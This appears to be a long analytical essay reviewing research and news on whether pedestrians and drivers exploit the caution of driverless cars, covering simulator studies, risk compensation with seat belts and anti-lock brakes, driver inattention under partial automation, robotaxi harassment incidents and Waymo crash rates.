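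The result is also hard to reconcile with the games for money, in which people treated a machine worse even though it was no more cautious than a person. One explanation is that the human driver in the pizza game was simulated too, so nobody had any reason to feel guilty about making that driver brake. In the Trust game, somebody lost real money if the second player was selfish. If so, virtual traffic is reasonable for studying fear but poorly suited to studying guilt. Traffic with real drivers would involve both, and a participant like Rojas could then have two reasons to pick the Waymo.

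Other people on the street made a large difference. When participants were alone, the predicted chance of crossing was 38%. A police officer on the pavement cut it to 16%, although crossing was not illegal in the game and the officer stopped people only half the time, in which case they lost that trial's points. A mother waiting with her child made no difference overall, although most participants said they would follow the rules in front of children in real traffic. A virtual pedestrian who walked into the road raised the figure to 74%, partly because he stopped the traffic, so participants who followed him crossed in front of cars that were already stationary. We can't tell from this result how far participants were copying him and how far they were using the gap he created. Still, it suggests one way a single forced stop could lead to several crossings.

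### People who hesitate

In other experiments, pedestrians have been no bolder in front of automated cars, and sometimes more timid. Şahin and colleagues describe a virtual-reality study in which 180 participants waited longer before crossing when some or all of the cars were automated. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) reviews a similar experiment that Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2019) ran in the Netherlands. The gap between cars affected whether people crossed, but the type of vehicle made no significant difference.

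These findings need not contradict the pizza experiment. Şahin and colleagues told their participants that automated cars would always yield, to imitate people already used to such cars. They suggest that this may explain why their participants did not hesitate as those in the larger study had. Someone who has never encountered a driverless car, and has not been told that it will yield, has good reason to wait and see how it behaves. On this reading, the pizza experiment shows how people act once they believe a car is cautious, but not how many would come to believe it on their own.

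People may quickly learn to exploit cautious machines. In the study with 180 participants, some teenagers noticed that the virtual cars reacted to them and began stepping back and forth in the road to play with the cars. Şahin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the automated cars did not yield. After a few had passed, participants preferred to cross anyway to save time, trusting what they had heard about the cars' emergency brakes over what they had just seen the cars do.

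*Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019) examined what makes people trust automated cars. Thirty participants, nearly all students, walked on a treadmill through a virtual town and carried balls across a road. The cars drove in one of three styles. Defensive cars began to react to a pedestrian from 50 metres away, normal ones from 30 and aggressive ones from 10. All the cars stopped for someone in their lane, but nobody told participants this.

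Participants trusted the cars less when they thought the driving was more aggressive, although a traffic light weakened this effect. Trust was also strongly correlated with how long people spent jaywalking. Driving style and the traffic light could have affected both, so the correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other. The study also had no human drivers for comparison.

Hulse watched how people behaved around real driverless vehicles during a trial of small shuttle pods in Greenwich, London, in a space shared with pedestrians and cyclists. The pods travelled at about 9 miles an hour with a steward on board. Of 66 pedestrians who reached a crossing point as a pod approached, 89% did not wait for it. Almost half of the 66 crossed in front of the pod, and most of the rest started across and then walked behind it. In earlier studies of human-driven vehicles at similar crossing points,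 between 60% and 65% did not wait. In the pod trial, 15% stepped off the kerb and then stopped, compared with 41% in one of the earlier studies.

Yet when a pod came towards people along the path, 95% moved aside, and when it came from behind, 73% did. According to most of the research that Hulse reviews, pedestrians usually dominate such encounters with human-driven vehicles. One young man who noticed a pod behind him deliberately stayed in front, so that it had to crawl after him until he made a rude gesture at it and let it through. He seems to have done this for fun or to annoy, since it saved him no time.

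Based on this evidence and a survey of 267 people who thought pedestrians would be no safer around driverless vehicles, Hulse concludes that the observations did not support Millard-Ball's prediction, though I would state that conclusion less firmly.

The crossing figures suggest boldness, but the passing figures suggest caution. The comparison with human-driven vehicles relies on studies from other places, where traffic was often faster, and people may step out readily in front of any vehicle moving at 9 miles an hour. The survey took place before the trial began, so it recorded what people imagined rather than what they learned. Hulse expects that behaviour could change as people gain experience with the vehicles.

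### Drivers

Some drivers, who have less to fear from a collision than pedestrians do, have said they would take advantage of autonomous cars' caution. The Christian Science Monitor's *Human drivers will probably bully self-driving cars* quotes a participant in a British study who said of these cars in 2016, "They’re going to stop and you’re just going to nip round."

In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea using an eleven-item questionnaire. Overall, drivers reported a stronger intention to bully automated vehicles than to bully other human drivers. The reported intention to drive aggressively was stronger among men than women, among younger people than older people, and among Chinese drivers than Korean drivers.

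Survey answers have no consequences for the people giving them, and people may play down how rudely they drive. But playing it down should affect the answers about both kinds of vehicle, so the difference between them is more believable than the level of either. "Bullying" might also include hostility, not just saving time. But the intention to bully was only weakly related to drivers' attitudes towards automated vehicles, which suggests that dislike of the technology was not the main motive.

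How drivers behave around automated vehicles may depend more on what they have heard about them than on whether they like them. Hulse cites work by Soni and colleagues (2022) indicating that drivers given positive information about automated vehicles may trust them more and behave more riskily around them. A manufacturer that advertises how reliably its cars avoid collisions could therefore encourage some drivers to cut in front of them.

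## Does risk-taking grow as people get used to a protective machine?

Most participants in these experiments had spent about an hour with the machine. People who encounter cautious cars every day have much longer to learn what they can get away with. Few people have been around driverless cars for years, but drivers have had seat belts and better brakes for decades, and researchers have argued for almost as long about whether this protection leads drivers to take more risks.

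Taking more risks because of a seat belt is risk compensation, not exploitation, but the long record on seat belts gives some idea of how much of a safety benefit people tend to offset with riskier behavior.

### The argument over belts and brakes

"The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975), by the economist Sam Peltzman, studied the safety rules that the United States introduced for cars in the 1960s. Peltzman argued that drivers responded to the extra protection by driving more dangerously. He claimed that the offset was "virtually complete", so the rules had not reduced road deaths. Some of the harm could also shift from drivers to other people, such as pedestrians, who have no seat belt or crumple zone to protect them when a speeding car hits them.

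The offset is the share of an expected safety benefit that is lost because people change their behaviour. Suppose a device makes each risky manoeuvre 25% less likely to end in injury. If drivers behave as before, injuries fall by 25%. If they attempt these manoeuvres 10% more often, injuries fall to 0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825 of the old level, a drop of 17.5%. The change in behaviour removes 7.5 of the expected 25 percentage points, so the offset is 30%. Drivers would have to attempt the manoeuvres a third more often to cancel the whole benefit.

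Peltzman's estimate was almost certainly too high. Critics who rechecked his data found many errors, and his model failed to predict death rates from before the rules. Between the 1960s and 2012, American road deaths per head fell by more than half, mostly because of the vehicle standards.

In 1982, Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, proposed a theory called risk homeostasis. In his theory, each driver has a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose from driving riskily or safely. When the road feels safer than their target, they speed up or pay less attention until the risk returns to that level. This would eventually offset the whole benefit of safety equipment, unless the equipment also changed how much risk people want.

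This claim is stronger than the argument about pedestrians and driverless cars requires. That argument gives no reason to expect a pedestrian to return to her old level of risk, so she may step out more often and still be in less danger than before.

Wilde pointed to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Road deaths dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier trend after about 18 months. He took this to mean that drivers were more careful while the roads felt dangerous and relaxed once they got used to the change. That seems plausible, but the change was obvious to every driver, so the Swedish case is a poor guide to how people respond to a device hidden under the bonnet.

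In a driving simulator at Simon Fraser University in Canada, 24 people each drove four ten-minute sessions. They paid fines for speeding, and causing an accident cost them either fifty cents or two dollars. They drove faster when speed limits were higher but didn't have more accidents, and they had far fewer accidents when the accident penalty was larger. Wilde's theory predicts both results, but the experiment doesn't show that people have a fixed target level of risk, because anyone who weighs gains against losses will take more care when an accident costs four times as much.

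### The Munich taxis

The best-known test on real roads used anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning under hard braking so the driver can still steer. The brakes had done well on test tracks, and one forecast for Germany was that severe crashes would fall by 10 to 15% if every car had them. Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm tested the opposite prediction, from Wilde's theory, that drivers would cancel the benefit by taking less care.

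According to a summary of the project, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, the researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Random assignment is the trial's great strength, because drivers who chose better brakes for themselves might have been more careful to begin with, or might have wanted them because they drove fast.

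The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many crashes as those without, and by some accounts slightly more. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated. For example, some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how safe they were in certain conditions.

Riskier driving may not be the only reason the benefit disappeared, since the two groups of taxis had different kinds of crashes. In early American data, too, cars with anti-lock brakes hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They may have run off the road more because anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning, so the car goes wherever a panicking driver steers it. British researchers found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that physical strength might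 play a part. Panicked steering and differences in strength could both affect crashes even if drivers felt no safer.

Studies in Canada, Denmark and Germany also found direct evidence that drivers adapt. People with anti-lock brakes tended to drive faster, follow more closely and brake later. So drivers in Munich probably did compensate to some extent, although we can't tell how much from the crash totals. Anti-lock brakes seem to work better on motorcycles. A 2010 American study found that models with them were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than models without them, although riders who choose such models may be more careful.

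### How large the offset usually is

The evidence on seat belts is less favourable to Wilde. When Newfoundland began to enforce a belt law, the share of drivers wearing belts rose from 16% to 77%, while in Nova Scotia, which had no such law at the time, it hardly changed. In both provinces, researchers recorded drivers' speed, whether they stopped at amber lights, how they turned left across traffic and how closely they followed other cars. These habits changed similarly in both places, except that Newfoundland drivers went *more slowly* on expressways after the law. An American study in 2003 also found no evidence that wearing belts had a significant effect on how people drove.

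A 1994 experiment found that people drove faster and less carefully when wearing a seat belt. But research across many kinds of protection has generally found that riskier behavior offsets less than half of the direct benefit, and almost none of it for some devices.

In their 1997 study of taxi drivers, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo noted that little was known about which features of a safety measure lead people to adapt. It probably matters whether people notice the protection. A driver can feel anti-lock brakes working during a hard stop on a wet road, but doesn't see the airbag until a crash.

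People may also need time to start relying on protection. In an experiment with bicycle helmets, adults who usually wore one rode more slowly without it, while those who didn't usually wear one rode at the same speed either way. This suggests that feeling protected isn't enough on its own to make people ride faster.

A car that yields to everyone scores high on both counts, since a person who steps out sees it brake and can see the same thing the next day. It also differs from a seat belt in how much protection it gives. Drivers can cancel a 25% reduction in danger by taking risks a third more often. If a driverless car made stepping into the road 99% less dangerous, pedestrians would have to do it a hundred times as often to cancel the benefit. They could force many more stops and still suffer fewer injuries. The passengers would put up with the delays and hard braking.

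### Help with steering

With haptic lane-keeping, a car's steering wheel gently pushes the driver's hands towards the centre of the lane. In *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle*, Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020) report that this support made driving in a simulator safer and more comfortable at a fixed speed. But when drivers could choose their speed, they drove faster with the support than without it, which cancelled these benefits.

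To counter this, the researchers reduced the support above the speed limit. Drivers who went faster than the limit lost some of the help that had made higher speeds comfortable, and drivers settled at around the limit, where they still had the support. Melman and colleagues think drivers adjusted their speed subconsciously.

They also warn of a loop that could form when a machine adjusts its help to the driver. A driver who feels supported takes more risks, and the machine responds with more support until it gradually takes over the driving. A lane-keeping system can break the loop by safely reducing its steering support at high speed, so that going faster no longer brings more help. This method would be hard to use at a crossing, because a driverless taxi can't safely brake less for someone who is already in the road.

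### A month with partial automation

Partial automation steers, accelerates and brakes on the motorway, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research organisation, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to record how people drive as they get used to partial automation.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an early trial in which volunteers drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without help.

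In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) used the same method to analyse 29 drivers in three groups. Each driver had a Volvo for four weeks. Trained observers coding the videos saw both hands off the wheel for less than 1% of highway driving in every group, with and without automation. A twelvefold increase in something this rare is less alarming than it sounds. Eating, grooming and handling phones or controls were much more common, at 12% to 23% of highway driving.

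The first two groups, of ten drivers each, were more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first, as expected if people grow bolder with experience. The other nine drivers did not follow this pattern. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that from the start, they were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

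These nine drivers differed from earlier participants in several ways. Volvo had updated the software by then, so the steering stayed on more continuously and the warnings were more insistent. The researchers had recruited them by how many highway miles they drove. In training, earlier participants heard mostly about what the system could and couldn't do, whereas these nine heard about its benefits and watched a researcher use it before they tried it. Any of these differences could explain why they relaxed so early. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a later account of the trial, suggests that the reason may have been the large amount of time they spent on roads where the system works well.

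If so, experience still matters, but people who drive long distances build it up in days rather than weeks. The training may matter too, since people can come to trust the machine from a demonstration as well as from their own driving.

### Learning the timing of a reminder

Tesla's Autopilot tried to keep drivers attentive by checking that they moved the steering wheel. If the car detected no movement for a while, it showed a small icon and a flashing blue light on the central screen. The driver could end this reminder by nudging the wheel or turning one of its dials. If he did nothing, the car usually began to beep after about 15 seconds. If he ignored the beeping, it slowed down and locked him out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

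*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through their first month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, 98% of which stopped at the icon and the light. In the table, an escalated reminder is one that went further, and the rates are estimates from a statistical model.

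| Week | Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers triggered the first reminder 26% more often than in the first week, but let it escalate 64% less often. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the reminder escalated.

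In the videos, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, measured from ten seconds before a typical reminder to ten seconds after it. The share of time that drivers spent on things other than driving, such as their phones, rose by 9 points. They took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both weeks, but once the reminder had stopped, they took their hands off again about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

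David Harkey, the president of IIHS, attributed this to the way people learn. If drivers learn from a car that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do that. In 126 cases, drivers used a knee or another body part. The car could not distinguish a knee from a hand, or a driver watching the road from one reading a message.

The reminders are an imperfect measure of distraction, though. In about half of the cases, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. The researchers also examined only the seconds around each reminder, so we don't know how attentive these drivers were for the rest of the trip. And one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts largely reflects that person's behavior.

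Still, I find this the clearest evidence that people learn a machine's limits through use. The drivers did more of what the car allowed and avoided what it penalized. Carelessness alone would not explain this, because careless drivers would have let more reminders escalate. Answering a message in the seconds before the next beep is therefore closer to exploitation than to absent-mindedness.

We don't know whether this made the roads more dangerous. Mueller and colleagues saw more frequent lapses of attention but fewer long ones, which are especially dangerous. IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, although the insurance records it used don't show whether a system was on at the time. Without a measured safety benefit, we can't tell whether there was one, or calculate how much of it drivers may have offset by looking at their phones.

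A system's design may affect the habits people form. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which drivers of such cars were 40 to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey covers only what people said they would do, but the result fits the idea that drivers who keep taking part in the steering have less opportunity to get used to not steering.

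### When the signal is wrong

Pedestrians can come to rely on a machine too. A driverless car has nobody to wave them across, so some designers want to give it lights that show when it is yielding. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when pedestrians get used to such a light and it then misleads them.

Researchers recruited 60 students and university employees, aged 18 to 35, for a simulator in Leeds where people could walk freely across a virtual one-lane road. In each of 50 trials, an automated car came round a corner at 48 km/h. It yielded in two-thirds of the ordinary trials, and a pulsing band of white light came on in three-quarters of the trials where it yielded. The light came on a second before the car began to brake for half of the participants, and a second after for the rest. The researchers told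 everyone in the consent form that the light meant the car was yielding, and that without it the car might or might not yield.

The researchers excluded seven people who kept walking out in front of cars that were not yielding. One of them had done so in 17 of 18 trials. The researchers argued that nobody crosses like that in real traffic. The exclusions left 28 people in the early-light group and 25 in the late-light group. The results were generally the same when the researchers included everyone in the analysis.

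On the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car drove on at full speed. Nineteen of the 53 participants, or 36%, were on the road when it passed. The groups barely differed, with ten people from the early-light group and nine from the late-light group. In the twelve earlier trials in which the car showed no light and did not yield, only four people were on the road.

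The car needed less than three seconds to cover the 38 metres, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about three seconds to cross the lane. Some participants saw that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back. Others were more than a metre into the road when the virtual car hit them.

By then, participants had seen the light 18 times in the main trials, and the car had yielded every time. Someone who started with no idea whether to believe the light, and learned only from these trials, would estimate a 95% chance that it would be right the next time. That is far below the 99.8% that the pedestrian in the earlier payoff table needed to justify stepping out. But the researchers had also told these participants what the light meant, and the participants knew a virtual car couldn't hurt them.

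Immediately after the failure, their average trust in the car fell to around 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. When the light worked again, trust recovered almost at once, but not to its earlier level, particularly in the early-light group. Both groups also stepped out later than they had before the failure.

The light failed again on the last trial. This time nobody in the early-light group was on the road, compared with five of the 25 people in the late-light group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to make people more reliant on it. They speculate that the early light gave people time to wait and check whether the car was slowing, while the late light left too little time to check and still benefit from the signal. The result needs replication, but it suggests that one bad experience can teach people to look at the car as well as the light, if they have time.

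These pedestrians followed the light's signal to cross, so they were not exploiting the car's caution. The experiment also doesn't show that practice made them reckless. They stepped out somewhat sooner as the trials went on and rated the crossings as slightly less risky, but the light never failed on an early trial. Just as many people might have walked out the first time they saw it, because they had already read that it meant the car was yielding.

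### Which habits form, and whether they carry over

People learn several things as they get used to a machine, and some take more experience than others. They can learn when it yields or helps from a few encounters, or from a consent form. Learning how late they can act takes more practice. In the Tesla trial, the biggest change came after the first week. People may also discover what the machine fails to detect, as drivers did when they used a knee to satisfy a steering sensor.

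The most dangerous of these for a pedestrian to learn by trial and error is how late she can act. An Autopilot driver who waited too long heard a beep, and if he still did nothing, he lost the system for the rest of the trip, so he could find the limit without crashing. A pedestrian who steps out a little closer to a driverless car each week gets no warning, except that the car brakes harder, before she is too close for it to stop.

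On a real street, a person might also go years without seeing a signal fail as it did in Leeds, and by then she may have stopped checking.

It would be worse still if people carried these habits over to cars driven by humans, but none of the studies described here tested this. A few results hint that people behave differently when they can tell whether a machine or a human is driving. The Volvo drivers were more distracted with Pilot Assist than when they drove the same car without it, and the pedestrians in Leeds waited longer to step out when a yielding car showed no light. But neither study compared how people behaved around ordinary cars before and after they got used to the machine.

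Whether a habit carries over probably depends on what the person has learned. Rojas's belief is about Waymos, so it gives her no reason to cut in front of a human driver. But a pedestrian who has got used to stepping off the kerb without looking will do so whatever is coming.

The driverless car in the earlier example needed about 10 metres to stop from 50 km/h. At the same speed, a human driver who takes a second to react travels almost 14 metres before braking and needs about 24 metres in all. If someone who has learned that she can safely step out 15 metres in front of a driverless car did the same with an alert, sober human driver, the car would reach her while she was still in the road and could kill her.

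## What has happened on streets shared with robotaxis?

Real streets can provide better evidence than simulators that people rely on a machine's caution, because a mistake on a street could injure them. But researchers observing a street usually see what people do without learning why.

### Hidden drivers and slow shuttles

Some early field studies used cars that only looked driverless. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as an empty car seat in *Ghost driver* and observed 67 people who encountered the car at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. Most handled the encounter smoothly as long as the car behaved predictably. Moore, Currano and colleagues (2019) used a similar disguise in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* and found that everyone crossed in front of the car without any explicit signal from it. Some hadn't noticed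 that the car seemed to have no driver, so they can't have been exploiting a machine.

The same group collected the exceptions in *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020). Over four years, they ran five studies in three countries with a car that carried fake sensors and stickers reading "Driverless Vehicle". They saw ten cases of deliberate interference, ranging from playful to aggressive. They call this "griefing", a term from online gaming for harassing other players by using the game in ways its designers did not intend. To work out a rate, we would need to know how many people the car passed.

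Moore and colleagues write that nobody knows how long griefing will take to "naturally subside", which assumes that it will. Pranks could plausibly subside because they get less funny with repetition, but queue-jumping is less likely to, because the seconds it saves are just as useful to the driver every time. The study with the disguised car couldn't test this, because few pedestrians would have met the car often enough to learn its habits, and the person inside the seat was driving it anyway.

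Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, studied small shuttles that drove themselves with an operator on board. The shuttles ran through the centres of La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece at 7 to 14 km/h. The researchers reviewed about 23 hours of video from cameras on one of the shuttles. They recorded an interaction whenever somebody entered the shuttle's path within about five metres of it, or stopped or changed course because of it. Of the 633 interactions, 516 fitted one of five categories.

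| What the other person did | Trikala | La Rochelle |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed ahead of the shuttle | 125 | 61 |
| Passed alongside it | 85 | 140 |
| Changed course | 36 | 27 |
| Stopped to let it go | 22 | 15 |
| "Tested" it | 3 | 2 |

The five tests were about 1% of the total, or roughly one every five hours, and none of the people involved appears to have been in a hurry. In Trikala, two middle-aged men jumped out on separate occasions to see if the shuttle would stop, and a teenage girl stuck out her leg as it approached. In La Rochelle, two teenage boys ran back and forth in front of a shuttle, and a man who stepped into its path seemed to be communicating with the operator.

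Anyone in a hurry would be among the 186 people who crossed ahead of the shuttle. Madigan and colleagues recorded whether each of them sped up and whether they looked at the vehicle, but these categories don't separate pedestrians who had priority from those who made the shuttle brake. We therefore can't learn much from the count of tests about how many people forced a stop to save time. In nine interactions at zebra crossings in Trikala, someone stopped to let the shuttle through even though they had priority.

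The coders also identified 14 near misses. Many seem to have come from inattention or confusion. One woman was standing in the lane with her back to the shuttle, and groups strolling near the cafés in La Rochelle were slow to notice it. Two happened at a pedestrian crossing where people seemed to expect the shuttle to stop, but it didn't stop completely. In a few, people may have been trying to cross first, such as an older man who broke into a run. Only one, in which a man suddenly jumped out at dusk, resembles a test of the shuttle.

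Both services had been running for about four months when the researchers filmed them. Even so, Madigan and colleagues think many of the people on video had encountered a shuttle only once or twice, and they leave open what would happen once the novelty wore off.

### Cutting in on Waymos

Drivers meet robotaxis at higher speeds and have more to gain by going first. Reports of drivers doing this go back to the test cars of the late 2010s. According to Gizmodo, Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving division, complained that other drivers followed its cars closely and sometimes denied them the right of way at four-way stops. Like Rojas's video, his complaint is evidence that the behaviour occurs, but not of how often it occurs or whether the same drivers treat everyone that way.

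Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, tried to measure whether drivers cut in differently ahead of Waymos than ahead of other vehicles. They used software to search 25,906 clips, each about nine seconds long, that Waymo had published of its cars and the traffic around them. The software found 706 occasions when a driver moved into the lane just ahead of a Waymo, and 3,172 when a driver did so ahead of another vehicle nearby. The totals don't show which kind of vehicle drivers cut in on more often, because each Waymo was surrounded by many other cars.

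| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of another vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap left behind the car cutting in | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers cutting in typically left two metres less room in front of a Waymo than in front of other vehicles. When the researchers compared only cases in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was still smaller for Waymos, at 7.51 metres compared with 9.25. But the closest cut-ins, which are the most dangerous if speeds are equal, were rarer in front of Waymos.

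Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may deliberately take gaps that they wouldn't take in front of a person, or they may adjust without thinking because the car brakes so smoothly. The researchers see the speeds as support for deliberate exploitation, since drivers cutting in on a Waymo were typically about 7 km/h faster than it, compared with about 4 km/h for other vehicles. They describe this as a higher closing speed, but a car that cuts in ahead at a higher speed is pulling away, so its driver needs less room. The larger speed difference could therefore explain some of the shorter gaps without any change in how people feel about Waymos. Matching the speed of the vehicle behind doesn't remove this difference.

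The draft paper's distance figures also conflict. It defines the minimum distance as the smallest separation at any point in the lane change, so the minimum can't exceed the gap at the moment of entry. But the reported median minimum for Waymos is 12.10 metres, above the 7.58-metre gap. At least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else.

The clips mostly show how Waymo's cars drove before 2021, according to Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* They compared the clips with video they shot from a helicopter above robotaxis in Phoenix in January 2023, and found that the clips underrepresented short following distances and sudden decelerations. Drivers in the clips also had little time to get used to robotaxis. The two-metre difference is worth checking with newer data, but it is weak evidence that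 drivers exploit Waymos today.

Research on following distance has similar difficulties. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies in which drivers followed automated cars more closely than they followed human drivers. In one experiment, only people who already believed in the technology did this. In another, aggressive drivers were the most prone to exploit automated cars. Other researchers doubt the findings from company recordings because the automated car does the recording and drives differently from the cars used for comparison. Following closely also isn't necessarily exploitation, since the car in front doesn't have to yield to the driver behind it.

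Rahmani and colleagues used recordings from Waymo and from Lyft, another company that tested automated cars, to study junctions with stop signs on every side, which is where Rojas goes out of turn. Human drivers behaved more consistently towards automated cars than towards each other. That fits the idea that drivers find the cars easier to predict, but the drivers could have been consistently polite rather than taking advantage of the cars. The study measured how narrowly vehicles missed each other and how hard they needed to brake, which doesn't directly show whose turn it was.

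The most direct test of the loop would be to follow the same streets for months and measure whether drivers push in more as they get used to robotaxis. None of these studies does this. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of traffic simulation, concludes that data tracking how people and automated cars interact over time, as the cars become more common, "currently do not exist at scale".

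### Standing in front of the car

News reports about robotaxis in 2025 and 2026 contain far more about people who stop the cars and keep them from leaving. In January 2026, Doug Fulop was riding through San Francisco in a Waymo with two other passengers when a man crossed in front of it, turned back and screamed at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Waymo's support staff told the passengers they would not direct the car away while someone stood near it. After about six minutes, bystanders cheering the man on distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

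This account comes from *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a New York Times report republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. The Times found that a police report supported Fulop's story. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and harassed its passenger, Amina Green, while the car waited for them to move. The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted with a new form of harassment* (2024) describes four passengers with similar experiences. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists a May 2026 attack in which vandals smashed a Waymo with a rider trapped inside.

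These people were hostile rather than in a hurry, and they needed the car's caution to last longer than Rojas does. She needs it to hesitate for a few seconds before they both drive on, but a person who wants to frighten a passenger needs it to stay stopped for as long as he stands there.

One case comes closer to exploitation for gain. In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up, then left after about five minutes. He took them for thieves. If he was right, they used the car's caution to try to steal his belongings. He still felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, and he was glad the car's cameras were recording.

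A Waymo spokeswoman called the attack on Fulop a "rare occurrence", and published cases are few compared with the 15 million trips the company provided in 2025. But reporters usually hear about such a case only if a passenger comes forward. They are even less likely to hear about queue-jumping, which leaves no frightened passenger and no police report, so the shortage of stories about it is poor evidence that it seldom happens.

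People can also become hostile to robotaxis for reasons unrelated to how readily the cars yield. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 public comments to California's regulator about paid robotaxi services in San Francisco. People objected to blocked traffic, lost jobs, surveillance by the cars' cameras and companies experimenting on residents without their consent. Making the cars less cautious might make them harder to hold in place, but it would not address any of these complaints.

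Many of the comments described the cars as unpredictable. People complained that they stopped for no apparent reason, and some said they failed to yield to pedestrians in crosswalks. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that documented similar allegations among hundreds of incidents involving Waymos. People who write to a regulator are more likely to have had bad experiences, so their comments don't show how the cars usually drive. But anyone who thinks the cars are unpredictable has a good reason not to step out in front of one. Rojas's certainty that the car will stop may be less common than the argument about exploitation assumes, especially now that Waymo's cars, according to the local news site SFist, drive somewhat more aggressively than they used to.

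### The crash record

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. They had 81% fewer crashes that caused injury. We would expect higher crash rates if people took far more risks around Waymos and those risks often ended in collisions.

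The researchers started with the reports that companies must send to the federal road safety agency. They couldn't compare these directly with police records, because companies had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and kept only crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, which left 736. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but not if somebody had complained of pain and then left the scene. Of the 159 crashes that remained, 89 involved Waymos, and 64 of those cars were driving without a human supervisor.

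Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles in that time, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. A 68% reduction implies about 4 per million for human drivers, or 200 crashes over the same distance. Because 64 crashes is a small sample, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere between about 59% and 75%, by a rough calculation. The result also depends on how the researchers sorted the reports and on mileage figures that Waymo supplies voluntarily. No other company publishes its driverless miles, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* says the findings generally agree with Waymo's own research.

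These figures count the crashes Waymos were involved in, whoever caused them, so a driver who cut in too closely and got hit would be among the 64. People may well have caused some of these crashes by relying on the cars to stop, but Waymo's rate would still have to triple to match human drivers' rate. This is good evidence that exploitation had not made Waymos more dangerous than ordinary cars by the end of 2024.

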